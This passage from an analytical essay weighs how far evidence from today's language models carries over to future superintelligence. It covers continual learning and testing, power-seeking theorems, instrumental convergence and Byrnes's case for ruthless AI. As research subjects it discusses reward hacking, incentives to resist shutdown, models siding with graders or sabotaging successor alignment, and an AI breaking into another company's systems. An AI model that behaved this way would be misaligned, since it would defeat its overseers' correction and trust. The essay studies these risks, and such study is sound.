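In 2026 this was mostly a future problem, because the leading language models still ran with fixed weights. Many researchers, including Richard Sutton's group, were working on continual learning, but nobody had publicly shown a leading model that learned from its users month after month without losing earlier abilities. Byrnes's sealed-box argument also centres on this missing ability. Adding it would do more than any other advance to answer his doubts about language models, but it would also weaken the tests that people run on them.

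However, AI systems can already do something like continual learning without changing their weights. Many AI products keep written notes from earlier sessions, and agents leave messages for one another. A model with fixed weights can behave quite differently after reading a thousand pages of notes that didn't exist when testers examined it. In Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, one agent's trick spread to others though nobody had updated any weights. Testing one freshly started agent would probably have missed this.

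At least people can read notes. Future systems might store their memories as lists of numbers, or update their weights between sessions, and then there would be no text to inspect. The design therefore determines how long a test result lasts and what it would take to renew it:

| How the system learns after release | What a test before release covers | What testers would have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
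| It doesn't | The system in use, in similar situations | Nothing, unless its use changes |
| It keeps written notes | The model, but not the effect of its notes | Tests with realistic notes, plus reading the notes |
| The developer updates all copies together | The system until the next update | The full set of tests for each update |
| Each copy learns from its own experience | A common ancestor of the copies | Tests of many different copies, indefinitely |

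### Can repeated testing keep pace?

The natural reply to Byrnes is that developers can test again, as they already do whenever they release a new version. A digital system is easier to test than a human employee because testers can copy it, freeze the copy's weights, run thousands of trials and then delete the copy. The original wouldn't learn anything from the trials, and the copy wouldn't change during them. If a copy fails, the developer can go back to the last one that passed.

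How well this works depends on how often the tests happen and how much they miss. Suppose testers examine the system every τ days, and each round has a probability d of catching a new problem. If problems can appear at any time, the average delay before testers catch one is

τ × (1/d − ½)

The delay is about five days with weekly tests that catch 80% of problems, and four and a half months with tests every three months that catch half of them. Automated tests could shorten the delay a lot, and AI may speed up testing as well as learning.

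Testers struggle to keep up even with fixed models. The AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its tests of how easy the model is to monitor when it works as an agent. With a new version every day, it would be much further behind. If every copy learned separately, as a personal assistant might from its owner, there could be millions of different systems to test. Testers could examine a random sample, which would work well for finding common problems but could easily miss a single copy that had picked up something unusual.

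Whether tests stay valid depends mostly on how fast the system learns compared with how fast it can be tested. A language model that its developer updates once a month, and only after it passes its tests, wouldn't be very different from today's models. But Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that can master a new field in a day of reading. If it were tested weekly, the results would always describe a less capable system than the one in use. A developer could pause its learning until each round of tests was finished, but the system would then spend most of the week without the ability that made it worth building.

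## Decide how much evidence from today's models carries over

Someone who expects superintelligence to come from a new paradigm still has only today's systems to study. It would be wasteful to ignore all the years of research on how language models behave because the next kind of AI may be different, but it would also be a mistake to assume the results describe a system that doesn't exist yet. Opinions on how much of this evidence is relevant range from nearly all of it to nearly none.

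### From "easy to control" to "nearly no data"

In 2023 Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that AI is easy to control, and estimated the risk that it causes human extinction at about 1%. Their case rests on how developers train neural networks. Developers can read every weight in a network and calculate which small change to each would improve its behaviour, whereas parents can only influence a child's brain indirectly, through examples, rewards and punishments. Developers can also reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment many times. Pope and Belrose argued that if a model were secretly planning to harm people, training would tend to dismantle and repurpose the circuitry behind the plan.

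Steven Byrnes replied that much of this is true of language models but not of AI in general. He asked them to say openly that their essay wouldn't apply if powerful AI were trained in a meaningfully different way. He pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain's learning doesn't necessarily erase it. He guessed that the reward-error signal that edits desires in a brain, and would do so in his brain-like AGI, is much cruder than the calculation that adjusts a language model's weights. He argued that the safety of such an AI would need a separate argument, but he didn't claim that it would be hard to control.

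Belrose rejected the condition, saying that her arguments hold for a very wide range of designs as long as developers optimise the network's internals directly. If an AI learns as it runs, she said, developers can let copies learn for a while in different environments and see what happens. Her argument is reasonable, because any digital neural network would give its developers this kind of access. But access only helps developers push a network accurately in the direction set by the training signal, even if that signal rewards the wrong thing.

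In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects future superintelligences to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current models. He considers this good news because lessons from current models will then be relevant. This expectation also makes him doubt any safety method that shows no sign of working today.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes five core assumptions, the first of which is that the current paradigm will continue. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of the plan becomes unnecessary. If a different paradigm takes over, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate", and DeepMind would have to fundamentally rethink its approach. But DeepMind defines the paradigm broadly, as learning and search with ever more computation and data, and counts AlphaGo as an example. The assumption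 could therefore cover an agent that learned only from reward, even though its competence would come from a different source than a language model's.

Thane Ruthenis thinks almost none of the evidence from today's models carries over. In December 2023 he argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that fears about superintelligence were always about systems that resemble humans in their ability to plot, deceive and steer the world towards their goals. If language models don't do this, he says, that shows only that they aren't the systems people were afraid of. He also thinks that whatever makes language models safe is what stops them from being generally intelligent, so a change that made them generally intelligent would also remove what makes them safe. In his example, an optimist correctly concludes that language models are safe, then changes the architecture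 slightly to get past a limitation, without noticing that the conclusion depended on that limitation.

The example is a good warning, but the title goes too far. One commenter replied that careful experiments on current models should yield significant data, and Ruthenis conceded that he might have been too keen on a clickbait title. Later events also weaken his case. He expected that language models wouldn't develop agency or do anything "really interesting", however far developers scaled up the training setup of the time. Developers then added a lot of RL, and by late 2026 language models had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had broken into another company's systems. This fits his idea that ability and danger arrive together. But it happened within the current approach, where researchers could measure it, so today's models did provide quite a lot of relevant data.

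In *sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), Byrnes expects superintelligence to be badly misaligned unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough, but he criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for using the misbehaviour of language models to support the same conclusion. Language models are nice and obedient in some contexts and mean, defiant or weird in others, so he thinks people should treat them as mixed evidence about superintelligence, or as irrelevant to it. He adds that if he did extrapolate from them, he would be much less pessimistic. More people should be this consistent. Anyone who ignores a reassuring experiment because it was done on a language model should ignore an alarming one for the same reason.

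### A rule for discounting evidence

These positions are easier to compare if each forecaster gives a number for how far the evidence transfers. Let t be the chance that the mechanism behind a finding about current systems also operates in the new one. Then

belief about the new system = t × (belief about current systems after the evidence) + (1 − t) × (prior for the new system)

The forecaster can use evidence about current systems if the new system shares the mechanism. Otherwise, they fall back on what they would have thought of the new system without that evidence.

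Suppose the question is whether an AI will be honest when nobody is checking. A forecaster starts at 0.5. After many good experiments on language models, they are at 0.9 for those. They think there is a 30% chance that whatever makes language models honest would also be at work in the successor. Their forecast for the successor should be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

Much of the debate is about t. None of the people above has put a figure on it, but the same evidence leads to very different forecasts as t varies:

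| t | Belief about the new system |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 |

With t at 0.3 and a prior of 0.5, no amount of evidence about language models can move the forecast above 0.65 or below 0.35. If another year of experiments raised the 0.9 to 0.99, the forecast would rise by less than 3 percentage points. If the forecaster instead learned that the mechanism is more widely shared than they thought, and raised t to 0.6, the forecast would rise by 12. Learning why language models are honest would therefore help more in predicting a successor than becoming more certain that they are.

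The prior needs as much thought as t. Byrnes has theoretical reasons to expect a reward-driven agent to be ruthless, so he would start far below 0.5. With a prior of 0.1, the forecast in the example falls from 0.62 to 0.34. Experiments on language models can also change the prior. If language models turned out much better than theorists expected, that is a reason to trust those theorists somewhat less about other designs.

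A shared paradigm is not enough reason to set t to 1 for a larger language model. In March 2026 OpenAI found that its models had little control over their chains of thought, but six months later GPT-6 Astra controlled its chain of thought most of the time. The value of t can also differ between properties of the same design, because an AI could share a language model's concepts but not its motives.

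### Two predictions from the 2010s

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

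That agent wasn't trained on text, and a researcher in 2020 could reasonably have considered it irrelevant to language models, which mostly just predicted text at the time. Then developers began training language models with RLVR, and the same failure appeared in them. A model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can write a good program or find a way to pass the tests without one. In June 2026 Byrnes complained that companies keep accidentally using buggy training environments that reward cheating.

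The finding carried over from the boat to the coding model even though they have almost nothing in common except a training method that strengthens whatever scores well, and a score that doesn't quite measure what its designers wanted. Suppose someone in 2017 was 90% sure that RL agents exploit flawed scores, and had a prior of 50% for other kinds of AI. For a model trained only to predict text, they might have set t at 0.1, which gives 54%. For a language model trained with a lot of RL, t should have been more like 0.9, which gives 86%. They could have made both forecasts without knowing which kind developers would build.

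Another prediction, from the 2010s, did much worse. Many people worried about AI that would follow instructions too literally, such as a household robot that is told to stop the baby crying and tapes its mouth shut. They assumed that programmers would have to write down what people value, or instil it by trial and error, and would leave something out. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, it wasn't clear how anyone would teach such a system human values. But chatbots learned from vast amounts of human text, and in ordinary conversation they usually understood what people meant. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, told Transformer that a pretrained model "understands human values fairly innately now".

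Some of those who made the prediction have a partial defence, because they had distinguished between understanding and caring. Rob Bensinger wrote in 2013 that a superintelligent AI could know perfectly what its makers meant and still not act on it. Chatbots haven't refuted that version of the prediction, but they count against it as a description of language models, because the early ones mostly understood what users meant and acted on it. Byrnes attributes this to imitation, and on his account the old worry would be more serious again for an AI that didn't learn that way.

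In both cases, the training signal was a better guide to whether the prediction would carry over than how advanced the system was or whether people called both systems "AI". These are only two cases, chosen with hindsight, so they don't prove a rule.

### Experiments that would work on another AI

Even if a finding about language models doesn't apply to a different kind of AI, the experiment that produced it might still work there. Researchers could repeat much of their work on language models, provided that people can train the new AI to do specific things and that it isn't already far more capable than they are.

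Black-box evaluations carry over most easily because they examine only a system's inputs and outputs, so they don't depend on its design. Tests for dangerous skills, and for whether an AI schemes or pretends to share its trainers' goals, would work much as they do now. Software that automatically questions a model and looks for bad behaviour could stay the same, as long as the new AI can communicate in a form the software can process.

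Researchers should also be able to repeat studies of model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that it can be studied, much as a biologist might breed mice with a particular disease. In one kind of study, a team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams compete to discover it. In another, researchers let a model learn to cheat on its training tasks and check whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. Neither kind of study requires a transformer. Developers might also reuse some honesty training, such as rewarding a model for admitting at the end of a task where it cut corners, if the new AI can give such a report.

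Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, sounds as if it would depend on the design much more. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested this on Mamba and RWKV, two language models that carry information forward in a running internal state instead of using standard attention. They tried three methods from transformer research. One changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity,

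h′ = h + α(m₁ − m₀)

where h is the activity, m₁ is its average on examples that show some trait, m₀ is its average on examples that don't, and α sets the strength. Another reads the model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers. The last tries to recover what a model knows after researchers have trained it to give false answers under certain conditions. Most of the techniques worked, and the running state made it possible to improve some of them.

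Newer work is divided on how far this goes. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports a near-complete match between the features inside Mamba and those inside a transformer called Pythia. A feature here is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a legal term. The match may be inflated, because the list of Pythia features was longer than the Mamba list, which gave each Mamba feature more candidates to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, is more cautious and reports that many techniques and insights don't apply directly to other architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a router sends each piece of work to a few specialised parts of the network. If researchers alter the activity at one point to see what it does, the routing further on may also change, which makes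 it hard to tell which change caused the result.

All of these networks were trained to predict text, so the results are good evidence about language models with a new architecture but much weaker evidence about systems that get their competence another way. Some interpretability methods split a network's activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. There is reason to expect these methods to work on those other systems too, because any AI with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for a given task.

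The bigger worry is that a test could run without problems on a new kind of AI but no longer measure the same trait. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. It may work because, in text written by people, the answers it looks for go together with flattery. In an AI that never learned from such text, the answers and the flattery could be unrelated. Model organisms have a similar problem, since a flaw that researchers train into an AI may differ from the flaw it would develop by itself, and the difference could be larger in a new paradigm. Researchers would have to check each test against behaviour they had seen in the new system, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time for that.

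### Do different networks learn the same things?

How serious that worry is depends partly on whether different AIs come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and convergence means that different networks give similar lists to the same pairs of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, researchers might one day translate the internal states of an unfamiliar AI into those of a language model and read them there.

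One way to measure agreement takes n items, finds the k nearest neighbours of each in both networks, and computes the average share of neighbours that the two have in common:

(1/n) Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

Aₖ(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in the first network, and Bₖ(i) is the set in the second. If the networks were unrelated, the score would average k/(n − 1), which is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. Other measures compare the whole layout at once.

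*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise scores on the second kind of measure. Wider networks, which use longer lists of numbers, score as more alike even if they are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and many studies report only the best match. Two networks with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs, so a high best score may be due to chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one network many times and checking how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, including between vision and language, but agreement about the distances between them did not.

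The result suggests that networks tend to agree about which items are close to each other but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this, finding that the relations between items also match on a large scale. It agrees that convergence is much weaker under measures that require closer numerical agreement. The evidence for some convergence seems solid. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

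Shared training data could explain much of the similarity between today's models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms with dissimilar spellings. This suggests the models had learned which words tend to occur together, more than a deeper structure that any intelligent system would discover. An AI that learned from its own experience wouldn't share those word statistics.

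Even where representations agree, the models may use them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They scored similarity from 0 to 1 and split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point, as they took in the problems, and 0.274 after it, as they produced their answers.

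Usama and Chang used a measure of overall layout, the kind that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, and their results show signs of that problem. Networks with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained ones scored 0.612, so a high score alone doesn't mean that two models have learned the same thing. The drop in score between early and late layers is harder to dismiss, because it appears within the same models on the same problems and width can't easily explain it.

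This gives forecasters moderate reason to expect that concepts will carry over to future AI, but almost no reason to expect that goals will, because systems with the same concepts can have different goals. Most of the evidence also comes from networks trained on human-made text or pictures. Researchers have found some similar representations in artificial networks and brains, which would matter for brain-like AGI, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that how closely they correspond is still controversial.

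A forecaster might start from values of t like these, which are judgments rather than measurements, and adjust them for a particular design.

| Finding about language models | Likely mechanism | t for a language model with a new architecture | t for an AI trained only on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exploit flawed scores | RL strengthens whatever earns reward | High | High |
| They usually act on what people mean | Imitation of human text, then feedback | High, but lower with much more RL | Low |
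| They share many concepts with one another | Similar data about the same world | High | Medium |
| People can read some of their reasoning | Limited depth and human language | Medium or low | Low |

### When today's models help build the next ones

Today's models could matter even if t were zero, because they may help to build whatever replaces them. In that case, their honesty would matter for the same reason an engineer's does, because people would be relying on their work, even if the new systems didn't resemble them.

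DeepMind's plan relies on this for superintelligence. DeepMind acknowledges that a superintelligence would have abilities the plan doesn't address, and defers those to later research. It expects that by then AI systems may have made human researchers obsolete, so earlier AIs that people have already aligned would design the later ones and align them better than humans could. DeepMind calls this bootstrapping, and points out that the AI has to "try its best" at work that people may be unable to check, which a model that is merely prevented from causing a disaster might not do.

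*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes the optimistic case. The first AIs that can compete with human researchers would face roughly the problem that people face now, which is to build a slightly more capable system that they can still trust. That system would then do the same for the next one. If each step succeeds with probability p, and no later step repairs a failure, then n steps all succeed with probability

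pⁿ

If each step has probability p of succeeding, all ten succeed about 90% of the time when p is 0.99, 60% when it is 0.95 and 35% when it is 0.9. p might rise as the researchers get smarter, but their problem also gets harder.

There is some evidence that alignment methods carry over a single small step, from one language model to a larger one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers and looked for ways to reduce ten specific failures in other models. For deception, their best method beat the ideas of experienced human researchers, still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and held up in a separate multi-turn audit. But the agents could measure their progress on these failures, and a change of paradigm would be a much bigger step. The same question about t would apply to language models that had to align a brain-like AGI, since most of what they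 know about alignment comes from work on language models.

Language models might also do harm here. A model with bad goals could sabotage the research or give the successor goals that suit the model rather than people. An honest but overconfident model could wrongly report that it had aligned its successor. If the models are good at research in general, they will also help people who want a more powerful successor and don't much care whether it is aligned. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* notes that several companies already skip alignment work entirely, though cheaper and clearer techniques might persuade some of them to do some.

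Today's AI may also influence its successors through text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the possibility that models trained on descriptions of dangerous AI learn that AIs are expected to be dangerous, and then behave accordingly. If so, what people and models write about AI today could affect any successor that learns by imitating human text.

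## Test arguments meant to hold for any design

A forecaster who doubts that evidence from language models applies to superintelligence can try to reason from what it means to be intelligent or to have a goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) predicted certain tendencies in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise don't limit the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to language models. If such an argument succeeds, its conclusion holds whichever kind of AI becomes superintelligent. But each argument assumes something about how the AI chooses its actions, and some designs may not fit that assumption.

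### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A search for the best plan works the same way whether the end is curing malaria or counting sand, so getting better at the search doesn't favour either. A system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever makes moral truths motivating. People often object that a sufficiently intelligent being would understand that cruelty is wrong, and perhaps a fully rational one would, but intelligence in Bostrom's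 sense doesn't require full rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way except that he never minds pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man could plan flawlessly even if this indifference is irrational.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis assumes very little about design. The exceptions he allows are minor. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, and a forecaster needs to know which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom points out that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice.

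The same paper also claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This claim does depend on the design. It is plausible if programmers have to write the goal in code, but much less clear for a language model, which picks up something like human manners from its training text and would be hard to turn into a single-minded counter of sand. Bostrom does allow that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit its owner's motives, and learning by imitation may pass on human motives in a similar but looser way.

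### What most goals have in common

Omohundro starts from the observation that very different goals call for some of the same steps. In a 2008 talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a chess-playing robot, once powerful enough, will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It can't play chess while it is off, and it plays better with more computing power. It will also protect its goal from being changed, since a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess.

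Omohundro said he didn't care whether an intelligent system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and that definition is itself an assumption about design. AlphaZero fits it while playing, and so would Byrnes's brain-like AGI. A network that outputs whatever a person would probably have written doesn't obviously fit. It might play decent chess by predicting the moves of good players, but that process wouldn't include a search for ways to stay switched on.

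Bostrom gives a more careful version, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of four superintelligences that want, respectively, paperclips, diamonds, a button kept pressed, and sapient beings having fun. Their best strategies would differ in detail, but all four would probably involve moving matter and energy efficiently.

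How strong the incentive is depends on the goal. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day, and its owner plans to switch it off tonight. The machine could spend the day trying to disable the switch. If it succeeds, with probability q, it will make 1,000 paperclips over the next 100 days. If it fails, the owner will switch it off at once and it will make none. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible over those 100 days should try if

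1,000 × q > 10

so a 1% chance of success is enough to break even. A machine that cares only about today's output has nothing to gain by trying, however likely it is to succeed. Bostrom states this condition openly: his argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future.

He adds other qualifications that people who cite the thesis tend to leave out. Software can copy itself, so an AI might not care much whether any particular copy survives as long as something with the same goal does. Strong rivals may already hold everything an agent would want to take, and Bostrom says nobody fully understands how such rivalry would affect the thesis. But even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an AI gathers. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then keep gathering resources to check the count repeatedly, if checking doesn't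 interfere with anything else it cares about.

Omohundro also allowed for an exception. The drives he describes will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and developers do try to counteract them. How well they succeed will depend on the methods available for the kind of AI they are building.

### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, suspected that fears of power-hungry AI came from projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show that machines could tend to seek power without such instincts. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible.

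They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over many reward functions. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. With n such places, the power is n/(n + 1).

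The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, in the unusual sense of most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the possible outcomes. In a simplified round of the video game Pac-Man, there are three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is worth 10 in two of them and a fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so staying alive is optimal for most rearrangements. If a living player could reach a thousand outcomes instead of two, staying alive would be optimal for 99.9% of rearrangements.

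The result about shutdown is a general version of this. It covers a finite environment in which shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, but the agent could settle in other states instead. The agent fully observes its environment and perfectly maximises its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour settling in another state as favour shutdown. If there are at least two other states to settle in, there is a real tendency away from shutdown, not just a tie.

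Because this is a theorem, critics can dispute only what it covers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. An agent can keep its options open without taking away anyone else's, and they say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

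Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement of optimality. They ask instead whether a decision-making process is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes, A, to a larger set, B. If every setting θ that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and these don't overlap with the rearrangements of other settings, then

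(number of rearrangements that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

In the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2. The condition is very broad. A process that picks outcomes at random satisfies it, and so does one that chooses death when given the number 1 and survival when given any number from 2 to 6. A process that chooses death whatever its settings does not satisfy it.

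For a trained AI, the settings might be the reward function, in which case the condition applies to the training process rather than the finished AI. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple. An algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the reward for each item doesn't change where it ends up. A better explorer can be trained to get the sword in another room just by rewarding it more for the sword than for the key. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more impressive training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an AI for any task. That would make power-seeking more common as methods improve, in any paradigm that works this way.

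The argument is clever, but it has two weaknesses as a forecast of trained systems. The first is that it counts reward functions, and developers don't pick theirs at random. A rare option can still be chosen deliberately. Only one of the 3,628,800 ways to order ten different books is alphabetical, yet a librarian can put them in that order. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. So the theorems give a reason to expect trouble if developers choose carelessly. How carefully they will choose, and how much control the choice gives them, depend on the method used to build the system.

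The other weakness is the step from a reward function to a goal. Turner and Tadepalli cite Turner's argument that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming the network's goal. They think different rewards would probably train different goals into an advanced agent, but they call this speculation. They also say their results don't cover AI that isn't retargetable.

Today's language models meet the condition only in part. A model that only predicts text isn't rewarded for outcomes in the world, so there are no such rewards to rearrange. A language model working as an agent is quite retargetable, since a user can tell it to book a flight or fix a bug. But if training has given it a firm habit, such as never disabling its own monitoring, it behaves in that respect like the process that always chooses the same thing. Whether a superintelligence would keep the habit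 is an empirical question that can't be settled with the theorem.

### Must a capable agent maximise something?

Another line of reasoning tries to show that any sufficiently capable AI will end up acting as if it maximised a single quantity, even if its makers intended nothing of the kind. Omohundro relies on it. In economics, an agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the action a for which

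Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

is largest, where P(o | a) is the probability it gives to outcome o after that action and U(o) is how much it values the outcome. According to Omohundro, any agent that doesn't behave as if it were doing this can lose resources for nothing. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they will pay $200 for each move to a city they like better, they spend $600 to get back to where they started. Competitors will exploit such weaknesses, he argues, and an AI that can modify itself will want to remove them before anyone does.

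Bostrom agrees with Omohundro about much else but isn't convinced that this pressure is strong. Arguments of this type usually involve a bookmaker who offers a series of bets that are each attractive but together guarantee a loss. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or doesn't bet, loses little by being slightly inconsistent, and it saves the effort of putting its beliefs in order. Omohundro himself says the AI will remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

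A deeper objection comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose 2018 argument Byrnes summarises in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. The theorem doesn't restrict what the agent's preferences are about. If they can be about the whole history of the world, including the agent's own actions, then any behaviour maximises something. Take whatever the agent does and define

U(h) = 1 if the agent acts that way throughout history h, and 0 otherwise

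We can always choose a utility function that an agent maximises perfectly, whatever the agent does. Even a brick maximises a function that assigns the highest utility to lying where it is. So the claim that capable agents maximise utility doesn't rule out any behaviour until someone adds a premise about what they value.

Byrnes makes the point with an example of self-defeating behaviour that Yudkowsky used in 2017, in which a diner keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and cycles through the same pizzas. But the diner may not care about pizza and may enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, in which case the cents are well spent. The behaviour is foolish only if the diner cares which pizza they end up with. Assuming that means assuming a preference about future states, which is close to what the argument was supposed to establish. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky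 and his colleagues define utilities over whole worlds, not over future outcomes. That may be right as a reading of Yudkowsky, but the theorem predicts less when utilities are defined that broadly.

One can also reject the premise that an agent can rank every pair of options. *The shutdown problem* proposes training agents to have no preference between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. Such an agent would have no preference between making 5 paperclips before a shutdown in one hour and making 8 before a shutdown in two hours. It would still have none if the 8 became 9, whereas an agent that had been exactly indifferent would now choose the 9. Since the trained agent doesn't prefer the later shutdown, it has no reason to give anything up to get one. It does prefer 9 paperclips to 8 when the shutdown time is the same, so it remains useful.

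It is an open question whether training could produce such preferences in a superintelligence and whether they would last. But the proposed preferences are coherent, and an agent with them could be very capable without the incentive that Omohundro considered universal. Anyone who argues that coherence rules out such an agent has to explain what it would lose by having these preferences.

### Byrnes's two routes

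Byrnes's argument is more interesting than the older ones because it doesn't claim that all intelligent systems are alike. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an AI can do impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a preferred future, and that imitation falls short of superintelligence. A superintelligence would therefore be a consequentialist whether it came from a new paradigm or a modified language model, and he thinks consequentialists are ruthless by default.

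Nobody has proved that there are only two ways. When a reader asked how Byrnes could know this, another commenter answered that these are the only two methods that have worked in decades of trying, and that any third one is beyond current understanding. That is a decent reason to favor the list, but a questionable basis for forecasts about paradigms that nobody has invented yet. The two categories also need to be very broad. One commenter counted evolution by natural selection as consequentialist learning on a very slow timescale, though evolution has no desires and makes no plans. As the term covers more kinds of search, it becomes less obvious that all of them produce a ruthless agent.

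The claim that imitation must fall short rests largely on Byrnes's sealed-box argument, which is plausible but unproven. His argument about language models has another gap, because it works only if the consequentialism that developers add overwhelms whatever good character the model had. He expects this to happen gradually, as continued learning dilutes what the model learned in pretraining.

Suppose each round of learning replaces 5% of whatever shapes the AI's behaviour. After 100 rounds,

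0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

of pretraining's influence remains, which supports Byrnes. But a commenter on the essay suggested that developers could keep training the model's character as it learns. If that made up a tenth of every round, its share would settle at around a tenth and stay there. The commenter put the chance that such methods produce "nice AIs" at more than 50%, and was a bit more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes would say that a tenth can't hold back the other nine tenths. He could be right, and the experiments in which o3 increasingly sided with its grader are some support for him. Still, what a tenth can do depends on how the training works, so the two routes don't automatically lead to the same forecast. Someone could reasonably think ruthlessness 90% likely on one and 40% likely on the other.

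### From consequentialism to ruthlessness

Byrnes expects ruthlessness because he thinks a powerful search finds every way of satisfying its objective, including ways its designers would hate. If the objective is "it's good if the human is happy", the search may find that forcibly drugging the human scores well. A system given the objective "it's bad to lie" may instead learn that it is bad to get caught lying. He says people who built such systems before language models became dominant know this from experience, and the burning boat in *CoastRunners* is the kind of example he has in mind.

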